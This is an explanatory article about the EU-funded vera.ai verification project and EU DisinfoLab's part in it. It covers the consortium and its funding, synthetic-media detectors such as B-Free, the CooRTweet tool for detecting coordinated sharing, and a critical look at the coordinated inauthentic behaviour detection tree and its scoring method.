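# EU DisinfoLab in vera.ai, the EU project on AI tools for verification

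## What was vera.ai, and what was EU DisinfoLab's part in it?

vera.ai, short for VERification Assisted by Artificial Intelligence, was a European research project that built tools for checking online content. It ran from September 2022 to October 2025 on money from Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, with further public funds from Britain and Switzerland. Fourteen organisations carried it out under one grant; in the vocabulary of EU research, they formed a consortium. They worked for journalists, fact-checkers and investigators, who often have very little time to decide whether a video is genuine. The same people also try to trace disinformation campaigns, meaning organised efforts to spread false or misleading content. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit that studies disinformation, was one of the fourteen and the only organisation of its kind among them.

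### EU DisinfoLab

EU DisinfoLab is a non-profit association under Belgian law, with Alexandre Alaphilippe as executive director, according to its legal notice. It dates its work in the field to 2017, and it joined the EU's register of lobbying organisations on 23 February 2018, according to LobbyFacts' *EU DisinfoLab*. Much of its work is connecting researchers, journalists, officials and activists through a newsletter, webinars and an annual conference. It also publishes research and takes positions on EU policy. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the law most relevant to this work. It requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services and give vetted researchers access to data. EU DisinfoLab has written methods for connecting investigations of campaigns with those risk assessments.

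EU DisinfoLab gets its money from EU project grants and private foundations. Luminate's *EU DisinfoLab* lists three grants from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, totalling US$307,000: $52,000 for the 2022 annual conference, $55,000 for project work in 2023, and $200,000 over 21 months from 2024. EU money comes project by project. In *The challenge of safeguarding Europe's information integrity* (2026), a brief that argues for protected funding for civil society, EU DisinfoLab complained that such short grants make it hard to keep skilled staff. It added that many groups like it depend on money from outside Europe, often from the United States, and that this money is shrinking. EU DisinfoLab has an interest in making this case, since the brief is a request for funds, but its project list fits the description of short-term funding, with five current projects and ten past ones, including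 vera.ai.

### The problem the project addressed

When a newsroom receives a striking video during an election, it has to find out whether the footage is real. This is harder than it was a few years ago because of synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered to look authentic. Examples in *vera.ai* (Papadopoulos, 2025), a slide presentation by the project's coordinator, include a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice that told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote, and a synthetic picture of a Palestinian carrying his children out of rubble.

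In *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, Papadopoulos pointed out that false information travels fast while a thorough check takes time and expertise. It also mixes text, pictures, video and sound and moves between platforms, and existing tools could not analyse all of this together. The project was based on the conclusion that newsrooms need AI because it can process data at a scale and speed that people cannot match, as Gaye (2023) wrote for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of Europe's public broadcasters.

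A newsroom that checks one video learns little about who is promoting it. The consortium therefore also aimed to expose campaigns and measure their impact, according to the official project description, CORDIS's *Fighting online disinformation with trustworthy AI solutions*. Two terms recur in this part of the work. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) means that accounts work together to spread content while misleading others about who they are or how popular the content is, though platforms define it differently. Coordinated sharing, a narrower term, means that several accounts repeatedly post the same or similar content within a short time. A program can measure it from the posts and their timestamps.

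The difference matters because honest people coordinate too. Supporters of a party may all share its manifesto within the same minute, and a program that looks for coordinated sharing will flag them. Whether they deceive anyone is a separate judgement, and much of EU DisinfoLab's research in vera.ai concerns how to make it. Its main product in the project was the CIB detection tree, a framework for examining a suspected campaign under four headings: coordination, authenticity, source and impact.

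### From InVID through WeVerify to vera.ai

vera.ai came at the end of a series of projects that began with InVID (2016 to 2018) and continued with WeVerify, according to *Completing vera.ai*, a retrospective by DW Innovation, the innovation unit of the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). WeVerify probably ended in November 2021, the date on EU DisinfoLab's project page. DW Innovation's earlier article, *vera.ai*, also gives late 2021, but the retrospective gives 2022.

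The most visible thing vera.ai inherited from the two earlier projects was the verification plugin, a free browser extension with tools for checking images, videos and other content. Many of vera.ai's own tools later reached users through it. The plugin had more than 53,000 users according to vera.ai's official description, and more than 70,000 a month by autumn 2022 according to DW Innovation. DW Innovation also reported that the new consortium had already delivered its first milestone, an updated version of the plugin. This took only weeks because WeVerify had done most of the groundwork.

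Seven of the fourteen vera.ai partners had already worked together in WeVerify. EU DisinfoLab counts WeVerify among its own past projects and describes it as a participatory approach to verification, with open-source algorithms and machine learning that keeps a person involved. It presents the launch of the plugin as an achievement of the whole project and does not claim to have programmed it. EU DisinfoLab's own contribution from those years was a method, the detection tree. It developed the first version in 2021, WeVerify's final year, and revised it under vera.ai.

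### Dates and money

vera.ai held Horizon Europe grant 101070093, under the call HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01. It started on 15 September 2022 and was due to last 36 months, until 14 September 2025. The consortium then obtained an extension of a month and a half, to 30 October 2025, as Spangenberg and Gentil explain in *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report* (2025).

EU DisinfoLab's publications give two other end dates. Its project page still lists the original one, 14 September, and its 2026 brief gives 14 November. The date of 30 October deserves more trust because it comes from D6.2, a deliverable (a report or product that a consortium must by contract submit to the European Commission). The figures in D6.2 stop at 14 September 2025, so they leave out the last six weeks of the project, including EU DisinfoLab's annual conference that October.

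vera.ai was a Research and Innovation Action, a type of grant that funds new knowledge and prototypes. DW Innovation stressed afterwards that the partners never intended to turn every result into a finished product or service, and that advancing research was just as important.

CORDIS's *Desinformation im Internet mit vertrauenswürdigen KI-Lösungen den Kampf ansagen*, the German version of the project entry, puts the EU contribution to vera.ai's coordinator at €778,750. The coordinator is a large technical institute responsible for the whole project, so its share is a poor guide to what a small policy-minded partner would get. A better guide to the scale of EU DisinfoLab's grants is its €212,500 share of ATHENA, a Horizon Europe project on foreign information manipulation that runs from 2023 to 2026, as listed in Research.fi's *An exposition on THe forEign informatioN mAnipulation and interference*.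 Its vera.ai share may have been quite different.

The German entry also lists the consortium as a coordinator, eleven participants and two further partners. Those two are presumably the University of Sheffield, in Britain, and the EBU, in Switzerland. The project had separate grants from Innovate UK and the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation.

### The consortium

Papadopoulos sorted the partners by function, and ATC's *VERification Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* names all fourteen. Put together, the two give this picture:

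| Function | Partners |
|---|---|
| Research (8) | Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH), Thessaloniki; Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), Bratislava; Fraunhofer; École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay; the universities of Amsterdam, Naples Federico II, Sheffield and Urbino |
| Companies (2) | Athens Technology Center (ATC); Sirma AI |
| News and fact-checking (2) | Agence France-Presse (AFP); Deutsche Welle |
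| Broadcasters' association (1) | European Broadcasting Union |
| Disinformation NGO (1) | EU DisinfoLab |

The mix of partners was deliberate, because the research groups could build detectors but do not work to news deadlines, and a tool that suits a laboratory may be useless in a newsroom. So the partners adopted what they called co-creation, in which future users help shape a tool while engineers are still building it. EBU (2022) set out its own aim in these terms at the start, and Gaye insisted that AI should serve fact-checkers as a tool, not replace them.

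Part of this plan was an approach called fact-checker-in-the-loop. A detector learns from examples, and it gets worse as forgers switch to generators that those examples don't cover, a problem researchers call concept drift. The usual remedy is to collect new examples and retrain the model, which is slow and costly. The consortium wanted to get the examples from fact-checkers' ordinary work. KInIT's *vera.ai* describes this most clearly: the project would gather feedback "as a side effect of verification workflows" and use it to adapt the models continuously. A journalist would run a suspicious picture through the plugin, get the model's estimate, and reach a verdict with the help of other evidence. That verdict would then be used to improve the model. The examples would come from the tens of thousands of real items that people check in the plugin and in Truly Media, a collaborative verification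 platform that ATC and Deutsche Welle own together.

After the project, Papadopoulos gave a looser account in the CORDIS article, describing continuous expert feedback and prototypes that the partners tested on real cases from the media organisations. That sounds more like repeated user testing than a model that learns from each verdict. Both are useful, but only such a model would deal with concept drift as the proposal had promised.

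### Who did what

CERTH coordinated the project through its Media Verification team. ATC coordinated the tools that users see and led exploitation, the EU's word for putting results to use after a project. KInIT worked on language technology for many languages and on identifying campaigns and their narratives. Deutsche Welle ran the website and social media accounts, contributed research, and led the work package (a block of related tasks) on dissemination. All partners logged their outreach in a spreadsheet that Deutsche Welle set up, so the outreach figures are the partners' own counts. Deutsche Welle used the spreadsheet to compile the results for the key performance indicators (KPIs), the numerical targets that the consortium had set itself at the outset.

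EU DisinfoLab's clearest responsibility was clustering, in the same work package. In EU research funding, clustering means organised cooperation between projects that work on the same subject. vera.ai cooperated mainly with other EU projects on AI and disinformation, through joint events and shared papers. The outreach deliverable names two authors, Jochen Spangenberg of Deutsche Welle and Inès Gentil of EU DisinfoLab. They state that Deutsche Welle produced the text except for the section on clustering, almost all of which EU DisinfoLab wrote and Deutsche Welle then edited and slightly expanded. That section takes up about five of the report's 45 pages. Clustering had its own task, Task 6.2, and EU DisinfoLab's authorship of the final account suggests that it played a leading part, but does not prove that it led the task.

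EU DisinfoLab's research belongs to the part of the project that dealt with campaigns. CORDIS's *vera.ai*, which lists the project's results, includes one deliverable on methods for detecting coordinated sharing and modelling campaigns, and another on the impact of disinformation and on platform algorithms. EU DisinfoLab published reports on coordination and impact under the project. They deal with how an investigator should weigh evidence, while the technical partners studied what a program could detect. Papadopoulos credited EU DisinfoLab with the 2024 version of the detection tree in a list of studies that also included University of Amsterdam work on "post-truth" online spaces.

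EU DisinfoLab's third role, validation, is less certain. The official description named it with Deutsche Welle, AFP and the EBU as the partners whose journalists and fact-checkers would validate the results. The EBU repeated this in October 2022, when it expected all of them to provide input and testing. Both texts predate the work and describe a plan. In 2026, DW Innovation described the evaluation of the tools as its own work, done in close cooperation with the EBU, and did not mention EU DisinfoLab as taking part. EU DisinfoLab's staff may well have tested tools, but the credit for designing and running the evaluation goes to DW Innovation and the EBU.

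The project's public record does not credit EU DisinfoLab with building detection software. Neither Alaphilippe nor Gentil is named as an author on any of the scientific publications CORDIS lists, and the papers there on image forensics, synthetic speech and machine-generated text come from the research partners. EU DisinfoLab does not present itself as a developer either. It offers future project partners dissemination and communications, research and investigations, and help with building a community. Its 2026 brief can still mislead readers, because it presents AI verification tools and explainable detection models as examples of what groups like EU DisinfoLab have achieved with current funding, without separating the organisation's work from that of the other thirteen partners.

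## What tools did the project produce, and how well do they work?

The consortium counted 23 tools and services that it had built or improved, according to DW Innovation. One of its KPIs was to integrate more than ten AI components into the verification plugin and Truly Media. *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) reported 23 components in 30 integrations, since some components went into several tools. A component counts towards that KPI whether or not it works well.

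The table groups the main tools by job. EU DisinfoLab developed none of them.

| Job | Tool or service | Main partner |
|---|---|---|
| Giving users one place to work | Verification plugin | AFP |
| | Verification Assistant, inside the plugin | University of Sheffield |
| | Truly Media | ATC |
| Detecting synthetic media | Synthetic image detector | CERTH and University of Naples |
| | Deepfake video detector | CERTH |
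| | Synthetic speech detector | Fraunhofer |
| | Machine-generated text detector | KInIT |
| Finding evidence | Database of Known Fakes | Ontotext (Sirma AI in the list of partners) |
| | Keyframe selection, near-duplicate search, geolocation | CERTH |
| Tracing campaigns | CooRTweet | University of Urbino |
| | Coordinated Sharing Detection Service | University of Urbino and ATC |
| | Alert system | University of Urbino |

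The plugin is for individual users, and its built-in Assistant suggests which tool to use and explains the results. Truly Media is for teams, who collect posts, assign tasks and work through a checklist together (Tsabouraki, 2025, *vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media*). The Database of Known Fakes holds about 190,000 claims from fact-checks and similar sources, so journalists can check whether an old fake has resurfaced. The keyframe service picks the most useful stills from a video and enhances faces and text in them.

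Each detector has a narrow task and returns a likelihood. The video detector estimates whether AI has swapped or re-enacted a face, according to EBU's *And that's a wrap!*, so it does not cover clips generated entirely by AI. Fraunhofer's fact sheet, *Synthetic Speech Detection*, describes a tool that scores a recording segment by segment, which helps when someone has spliced a few fake words into a genuine speech. Each score is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how well the segment fits synthetic speech with how well it fits a real voice.

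### How one image detector works

The plugin's synthetic image detector uses models from CERTH and the University of Naples, according to EBU's *veraAI Tutorial 5* (2025). One of the Naples models is B-Free, which Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues present in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024). The vera.ai project partly funded its development.

They started from a weakness in training data. A detector learns from a pile of real images and a pile of fakes, and it will use any difference between the two. If the real photos are JPEG files and the fakes are PNG files, it may learn to recognise the file format. It then scores very well in the laboratory and fails on pictures from the web. B-Free's developers tried to remove such differences by making the fakes out of the real photos:

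1. They took 51,517 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes.
2. They gave each photo to Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that can fill in missing areas, but marked no area as missing. The generator redrew the whole photo with the same content and left its own faint traces in it.
3. They made more fakes by having the generator replace an object in the photo. In some versions they put the original background back, so that only part of the picture was synthetic. With six fakes for each photo, they had 309,102.
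4. They compressed, blurred, rescaled and added noise to the images, because social media do similar damage.
5. They trained a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to separate real from fake. They used large crops and never shrank a whole image to fit, since resizing washes out the traces.
6. For a new picture, the network scores one or more crops and averages the results. A score above 0.5 counts as fake.

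Guillaro and colleagues measured the detector B-Free's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of real images and the percentage of fakes it identifies correctly. Random guessing would give 50%. B-Free averaged 96.3% across seven generators and three sets of pictures from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, compared with 75.6% for the best of 15 other detectors. Its lowest score in these tests was 86.2%, on the Reddit pictures. B-Free averaged 90.4% on three further datasets, but another detector did better on one of them, scoring 96.1% to B-Free's 86.2%.

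Most of the gain came from the training data. When the team matched real and fake images only by text description, the same network scored 61.9%. Redrawing the photos raised this to 81.4%, and adding the object swaps and image damage raised it above 96%. The 61.9% version usually gave fake images a higher "fake" score than real ones, but its cutoff for calling an image fake was in the wrong place. Researchers can correct the cutoff using a batch of labelled examples, which a journalist with one picture doesn't have.

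The developers also collected 1,400 real and fake images that had gone viral, including several copies of the same picture. Repeated reposting degrades a file. After a day, most of the other detectors fell below 70%, while B-Free stayed at around 92%.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

An image generator leaves traces that depend on how it builds a picture. Some generators, for instance, enlarge a small internal image in steps, which produces regular peaks in the picture's spatial frequency spectrum. A detector trained to recognize one generator's traces may miss images made by another.

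DMID, an earlier detector from the Naples group, was trained on images from a type of generator called latent diffusion. In tests by Guillaro and colleagues, it scored 100% on Midjourney images but 50% on images from DALL·E 3, no better than chance. The consortium had identified this weakness in its first year, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. Bougueffa Eutamene, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK-IL*, still describe detectors that often fail on images from generators they were not trained on.

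CERTH's SPAI instead learns the frequency patterns of real images. According to *FiSeR* (2026), a paper on another detector, it assumes that these patterns are more stable than those of fakes. This approach is attractive because cameras change more slowly than image generators. SPAI then compares the original picture with versions that contain only its coarse or only its fine detail.

B-Free's developers ran the tests themselves, and the newest generators they included, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, date from 2024, so the results give little assurance about its performance on the generators of late 2026. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on a generator that works in a completely different way, and they warn that an attacker could alter an image to fool it.

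Their comparison is also close to an outside check on another project tool, CERTH's detector RINE, which averaged 65%. The testers had a rival detector to promote, but they also showed that RINE rose to 83.2% when they retrained it on their data. The version they first tested had been trained on images from ProGAN, an old generator, and the plugin has since received a newer version of RINE.

### What reached the plugin's users

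AFP released new detectors in stages, first to its own developers, then to the whole consortium, and then to registered beta testers. In September 2025, as the project was ending, Teyssou and colleagues still listed SPAI and three variants of B-Free as open only to consortium members, and AFP was still comparing models. Most plugin users therefore probably did not yet have B-Free, the detector that scored 96.3%.

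AFP was cautious mainly because of false positives, which are genuine pictures that a detector labels as synthetic. If a detector is right about 96% of both fake and genuine pictures, and a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures of which 50 are fake, the detector will flag 48 fakes and 38 genuine pictures. Nearly half of its alarms will be wrong. Teyssou and colleagues found that users soon lose trust in a tool that often raises false alarms.

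The plugin could spread such errors by reusing earlier results. When a model gives a picture a score of 70% or more, the plugin stores the result and shows it to anyone who later submits a similar picture. This helps when a copy is too degraded to analyse, but if the first result was wrong, the plugin shows later users the same mistake as additional evidence. AFP said the problem was only partially resolved, and for now it deploys only models with few false positives in its own evaluations.

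The older models were not trained to handle WebP, a common web image format, so their scores for WebP files were meaningless. The newer models can process these files. Since August 2025, the plugin has also read C2PA data, a signed record of origin that Adobe Firefly and ChatGPT attach to their images. This record is stronger evidence than a likelihood score, but it helps only if it is still attached to the file.

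### How CooRTweet finds coordinated sharing

To find out who is spreading a fake picture, the Urbino team relied on Nicola Righetti and Paul Balluff's *CooRTweet* (2025), a free, open-source package for the programming language R. For each post, it needs the account, the time, and the link, text, hashtag or image that was shared.

CooRTweet looks for pairs of accounts that shared the same object within a set time window, and counts how often each pair did so. Say two accounts post the same link 40 seconds apart, and do this with five different links. With a window of two minutes, the program connects them by a line with a weight of five. A third account that posts one of the links an hour later gets no line. In the resulting network of accounts, the user sets how heavy a line must be to count as coordination. The default threshold is the median weight, and the program marks lighter lines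 instead of deleting them.

*Coordinated Sharing Detection Service User Interface* (Righetti, 2025) defines coordinated behaviour as groups of accounts trying to make content artificially more visible, but the program measures only timing and repetition.

In *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods* (D4.2), Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025) combined CooRTweet with CERTH's search for near-duplicate videos, so that accounts could be linked even when the videos they shared were not exact copies. They ran the combined tools on 8,638 videos from four platforms around the 2025 German election and found 78 groups of accounts, the largest with 22 members. Some groups spanned more than one platform. Fraunhofer's audio matching, used in a similar way on TikTok, found links between accounts that comparing video descriptions alone had missed.

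### The 92% result

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign. An exception is the set of 801 Twitter accounts run by South Korea's National Intelligence Service that Keller and colleagues studied in 2019. Righetti and Balluff tested CooRTweet on these accounts, and D4.2 reports "92% accuracy in identifying coordinated networks".

The table that D4.2 reproduces from their paper shows that this figure is recall, the share of known accounts that the program found (737 of 801). Recall does not measure how many of the accounts in the network belonged there. The known agents made up 3% of the network's 24,507 accounts. The test can't show which of the others, if any, were undiscovered agents or people who coordinated for their own reasons, and many may simply have retweeted the same popular posts.

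CooRTweet's results depend heavily on the threshold. With the stricter settings that Keller and colleagues had used, it found 687 of the accounts, or 86%, in a network of 5,042. Keller and colleagues had found 642, or 80%, in a network of 3,626. CooRTweet improved on their method partly because it can combine retweets with identical tweets. Looser settings raised its share from 86% to 92%, but they also produced a network almost five times as large, which an investigator would have to sort through.

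### Monitoring TikTok

From December 2024 to June 2025, the Urbino team ran CooRTweet daily on a pool of TikTok accounts that grew to more than 4,800. The tool processed over 1.26 million posts and identified 2,521 (0.2%) as coordinated. The pool began with accounts that were already under suspicion, so this percentage cannot be generalized to TikTok as a whole.

D4.2 reports 8,574 "account instances" for the 2,521 posts. Each account must have posted something, so 2,521 is probably the number of distinct pieces of content. If so, the 0.2% understates the share of uploads that were coordinated. The 2,248 networks appear to be a sum of daily counts, which can include the same group many times.

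CooRTweet's edge weight setting is also easy to misread. It is a percentile, so a value of 0.9 keeps roughly the tenth of account pairs that coincide most often, but Giglietto and colleagues explain it as 90% similarity between posts. The package guide, *Introduction to CooRTweet*, uses 0.5, the median, in its example.

Data collection worked on 136 days and failed on 70, mostly because of limits in TikTok's research interface. Some of the networks pushed political content, both for and against Donald Trump, but most just recycled material such as viral Reddit stories to attract views.

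### The alert system and the end of CrowdTangle

The same team built a system that searched Facebook continuously. It began in October 2023 with a list of 1,225 pages and public groups, each of which had repeatedly shared at least four links that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false. Every six hours, the system used CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for following public posts, to collect posts that were doing better than usual for the account. It then searched for copies and for accounts that had shared them almost simultaneously. Accounts that appeared repeatedly were added to the list, and fact-checkers received alerts through Slack and a news feed.

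In ten months the system found 7,068 coordinated posts, 10,681 coordinated links and 2,126 new accounts. A wider analysis mapped 14,832 accounts in 207 communities, and almost half of the accounts were in Latin America. The largest community, with 1,842 accounts, supported the Mexican president Andrés Manuel López Obrador and his party. Others included casino promoters, pro-Russian groups, an autism awareness network and fan pages about cats. Someone still has to check which of these communities deceive people.

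The system stopped on 14 August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle. In April 2025 Fabio Giglietto, D4.2's lead author, concluded that it could not run on the replacement, the Meta Content Library. The library offers some better data, including view counts, but researchers must work in a sealed environment from which they can't send alerts automatically. The library also can't schedule searches, and it gives posts internal numbers that a fact-checker can't use to find them on Facebook.

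D4.2 credits the system with identifying over 400,000 posts about Pope Francis's health in a single week, many with an AI-altered collage of images. This is one of the system's best-known successes, but an annex dates the discovery to late February 2025, six months after the system had stopped, so the automatic alerts can't have caught the campaign. The researchers most likely used the system's method and account lists by hand. The campaign may well have been as large as they report, though the annex notes that the terms of the Meta Content Library prevent the team from sharing the data.

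The date also affects whether the project met its KPI of 50,000 accounts or incidents "successfully suggested to media professionals". Giglietto and colleagues report that the project exceeded this target, and they give the Pope posts as their first example. None of their other detection counts reaches 50,000. The figure of 1.26 million TikTok posts covers all those the team processed, and it flagged only a small fraction of them.

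The case still shows well how the tools can be used together. The Urbino team loaded the posts into the Coordinated Sharing Detection Service, which lets people use CooRTweet without programming. One account in the resulting network was named "Molly Katherine", and the plugin's image detector rated its profile photo as very likely AI-generated.

### What users made of the tools

Deutsche Welle and the EBU followed the plan for co-creation by inviting journalists, designers and academics to workshops and test sessions, and more than 50 people took part. DW Innovation concluded that developers must design for trust from the start, because journalists must avoid mistakes.

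AFP learned that people often skim a results page and misjudge what a score means, so it added a gauge in traffic-light colours and a short statement of the main finding, with the details underneath. In February 2025, about ten testers, mostly investigative journalists and open-source investigators, found the front page of the Coordinated Sharing Detection Service too dense and some of its terms confusing. After changes, seven testers in June found the service easy to use.

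These sessions improved the design, but they were small and mostly about usability. They did not measure whether journalists reach correct verdicts more often with the tools than without them.

### Use, and what remains in late 2026

The plugin had 150,000 active users a week in September 2025, according to Chrome Web Store figures that Teyssou and colleagues cite, and more than 160,000 in early 2026, according to DW Innovation. The Media & Learning Association's *vera.ai* (2026), a review for educators, gives only 100,000 a month, which may be an older number. None of these figures shows how many people use the AI detectors, because the plugin also offers reverse image search and other simpler tools that journalists relied on before vera.ai.

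The plugin has the clearest evidence of continued maintenance among the main tools. AFP promised to keep it free, and the Media & Learning Association reports an update in July 2026. The plugin's developers still label its AI detectors experimental, and the association advises readers to treat a result as a first signal. The association also warns against using the deepfake and voice-clone detectors on sensitive material, because they upload files to project servers. The plugin no longer works in Firefox because AFP found it too complex to maintain two versions.

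Newsrooms still use Truly Media, and Ontotext planned to keep a public version of the Database of Known Fakes online. CORDIS reported after the project that the partners were still supporting the tools. The future of the Verification Assistant is less certain, because Sheffield was looking for new funding to maintain it when the project ended.

Much of the underlying research is open to anyone who can program. CooRTweet is free to download. According to the fact sheet *B-Free* (2025), the Naples group has published B-Free's code. AI-on-Demand, an EU platform for sharing AI resources, offers twelve items from the project, including RINE. The Coordinated Sharing Detection Service requires no programming, but users have to supply their own data, which has been hard to get since CrowdTangle closed.

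## How does EU DisinfoLab judge whether a campaign is coordinated, and what impact it had?

EU DisinfoLab's methods are checklists for human investigators, unlike CooRTweet, which is software. Investigators who suspect a campaign look for warning signs, such as accounts that post the same text seconds apart, and weigh them together. EU DisinfoLab judges impact mostly by how far the content spread, because changes in people's beliefs are much harder to measure.

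### What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB) in 2018. It refers to how accounts behave, so their posts may be true. *The Authenticity Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021) compared Facebook's rules with Twitter's. Facebook's definition required fake accounts to be central to the network, while Twitter focused more on spam and other manipulation of the platform. A network of real people could therefore fall outside Facebook's definition and still break Twitter's rules.

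The Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which platforms sign voluntarily, rules out taking part in coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), as the Romanian digital rights group ApTI points out. But *Revisit the Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour detection tree* (Romero Vicente, 2024) found no specific definition of CIB in EU regulation. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, now has a working definition in its fourth threat report, which again depends on "multiple fake or inauthentic accounts".

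EU DisinfoLab's own definition is broader than Facebook's. Romero Vicente defines CIB as falsifying how content is distributed and amplified, in a coordinated and non-organic way. The accounts may be real or fake, and automated or run by hand. This includes campaigns that Facebook's definition leaves out, such as one in which real people agree to manipulate a debate. The broader definition is also harder to apply. An investigator can often show that an account is fake, but "non-organic" is a much vaguer criterion, and it might describe a party's supporters who all post at an agreed hour. EU DisinfoLab also requires a shared aim to deceive, which excludes those supporters in principle, but outsiders can rarely observe an aim.

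Platforms may benefit from some of the vagueness. According to Giglietto and colleagues, the Australian researcher Timothy Graham argued at a 2024 conference organised by vera.ai partners that platforms enforce their authenticity rules selectively and tolerate inauthentic activity that makes them money.

### The detection tree

Antoine Grégoire, a researcher at EU DisinfoLab, published the first coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) detection tree as four articles between April and September 2021, as part of WeVerify. The tree drew on the methods of independent investigators and on the reports that platforms publish when they remove networks. Grégoire wanted researchers to be able to present their evidence in terms the platforms would recognise.

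*The Coordination Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021) sets out the central rule, which is to look for both a network and coordination within it. Either one alone is normal on social media, since friends form networks and strangers share the same joke. In one example, many accounts attacked EU DisinfoLab on Twitter with very similar messages, sometimes less than three seconds apart, after it published Indian Chronicles, an investigation of a network that used the names of dead people and defunct organisations. Twitter later removed about 600 accounts. But Grégoire warned that the method would produce false positives, which only people could weed out.

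The 2024 revision combined the four articles in one document, reconsidered the definition and added a set of tools and a discussion of AI. Romero Vicente (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour Detection Tree*, a slide presentation, lists indicators for each branch. These are some of them:

| Branch | What the investigator asks | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Are the accounts working together to deceive? | Accounts created around the same time; the same text in several languages; several accounts using one IP address |
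| Authenticity | Do they misrepresent themselves or their content? | Dormant accounts that suddenly resume posting; stolen pictures; names made of random letters and numbers |
| Source | Who started it? | The first accounts to engage; shared registration details; accounts already in fact-checkers' archives |
| Impact | How far did it spread, and with what effect? | Coverage in the media; amplification by public figures; use of several platforms |

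Romero Vicente compares the indicators to symptoms because no single one proves coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), but a combination can point to it. The source branch is the hardest to complete because such campaigns are designed to hide who runs them. Since vera.ai ended, EU DisinfoLab has continued this work by facilitating the working group behind DFRLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026), which aims to raise the standard of evidence for saying who is responsible for foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI).

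AI affects every branch, and Romero Vicente calls it "enemy & ally". It can write different text and generate a different face for each account, so investigators searching for copies will find fewer. It can also run convincing personas, simulate engagement and leave misleading traces of who is responsible. But investigators can use AI too, to search large datasets for patterns and to recognise technical infrastructure that an operator has used before.

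The revision also warns against treating automation as proof of coordination, since people can coordinate by hand. Some of the older signs are now less reliable. In 2021 Grégoire advised checking profile pictures for mismatched ears and identical eye positions, which were flaws of the image generators of the time. The 2025 slides still list poor translation and spelling mistakes, which a competent operator can now avoid with AI.

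### Turning the tree into a score

Romero Vicente (2025), in *Visual assessment of Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour in disinformation campaigns*, turned the tree into a score from 0 to 100%. Giglietto and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The investigator goes through fifty indicators and marks whether each one is present in the campaign.
2. All indicators have equal weight. The score is the percentage found, so with fifty indicators each one adds two points.
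3. A score below 25% means a low likelihood of CIB, 25% to 75% a medium likelihood, and above 75% a high one.

Coloured gauges show the result for each branch and overall. Green means a high likelihood of CIB and red a low one, the opposite of what many readers will expect from a warning.

EU DisinfoLab applied the method to three campaigns that others had already investigated:

- **Operation Overload, 64%.** This pro-Russian operation sent fake content to European newsrooms and fact-checkers and urged them to verify it, which wasted their time. The organisations CheckFirst and Reset.tech exposed it in 2024. EU DisinfoLab found strong signs of coordination, inauthenticity and wide distribution, including identical texts and AI-generated images.
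- **The TikTok campaign against Oleksii Reznikov, 64%.** More than 12,800 accounts spread false corruption allegations against Ukraine's former defence minister, often with AI-generated voices in several languages. DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence operations, and BBC Verify uncovered it in 2023.
- **QAnon's "Save the Children", 32%.** In 2020 followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory took over a genuine children's charity hashtag. The campaign had a large impact, but most of its spread looked organic, and there was little technical evidence of central control.

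The ranking is plausible, but all three scores fall in the method's medium band, so a network of more than 12,800 TikTok accounts gets the same rating as a mostly organic movement. Giglietto and colleagues distinguish the two by calling 64% "medium-high" and 32% "medium-low".

### What happens when data are missing

Giglietto and colleagues acknowledge that investigators often can't check every indicator, because the data are unavailable, the indicator is irrelevant, or the original investigation did not cover it. They don't explain how to score such indicators. In their only example, 40 of 50 indicators give 80%, which means dividing by all 50. If investigators always divide by the full number, an indicator that nobody could check counts as absent.

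Suppose an investigator finds 32 of the 50 indicators and can't assess ten others. Dividing by 50 gives 64%, a medium likelihood, but with the same evidence, dividing by the 40 that the investigator could assess gives 80%, a high likelihood. Excluding even eight unassessed indicators would move this campaign into the high band. The safest solution would be to report a range, here from 64% if none of the ten is present to 84% if all are.

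The three published scores are all even numbers, as they would be if the investigator divided by fifty. That is consistent with the simple method but doesn't prove that EU DisinfoLab used it every time.

Gaps in the data are also likely to be common. About six of the indicators in the slides concern IP addresses, devices or requests to a platform's servers, which the platform can see but a journalist usually can't. Some campaigns have also had much more scrutiny than others. Giglietto and colleagues cite detailed investigations for the two Russian cases, but only EU DisinfoLab's glossary of disinformation terms for QAnon. The 32% may therefore partly reflect how little forensic work was available for the assessment.

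### Is the score a probability?

EU DisinfoLab's summary of the method calls the result a "probability score". But a patient who has 32 of the 50 symptoms in a medical textbook does not therefore have a 64% chance of having the disease. For the score to be a probability, about 64% of the campaigns that score 64% would have to be CIB. To check that, EU DisinfoLab would need to score many campaigns, including innocent ones, and compare the results with what investigators later established. Three campaigns that others had already exposed are not enough for this test.

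Equal weights make the problem worse. Several accounts run from the same device add two points, and so does a campaign on several platforms, although the first is strong evidence of a common operator and the second is ordinary marketing. If the score uses the indicators listed in the slides, authenticity also counts for much more than the other branches, because it has about 19 indicators and each of the others has only 10 to 12. Some signs appear twice, such as unusually high numbers of likes, which count under both authenticity and impact.

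Including impact in the score at all is a more basic problem. Media coverage raises the score and a lack of attention lowers it, but neither changes how inauthentic a campaign is.

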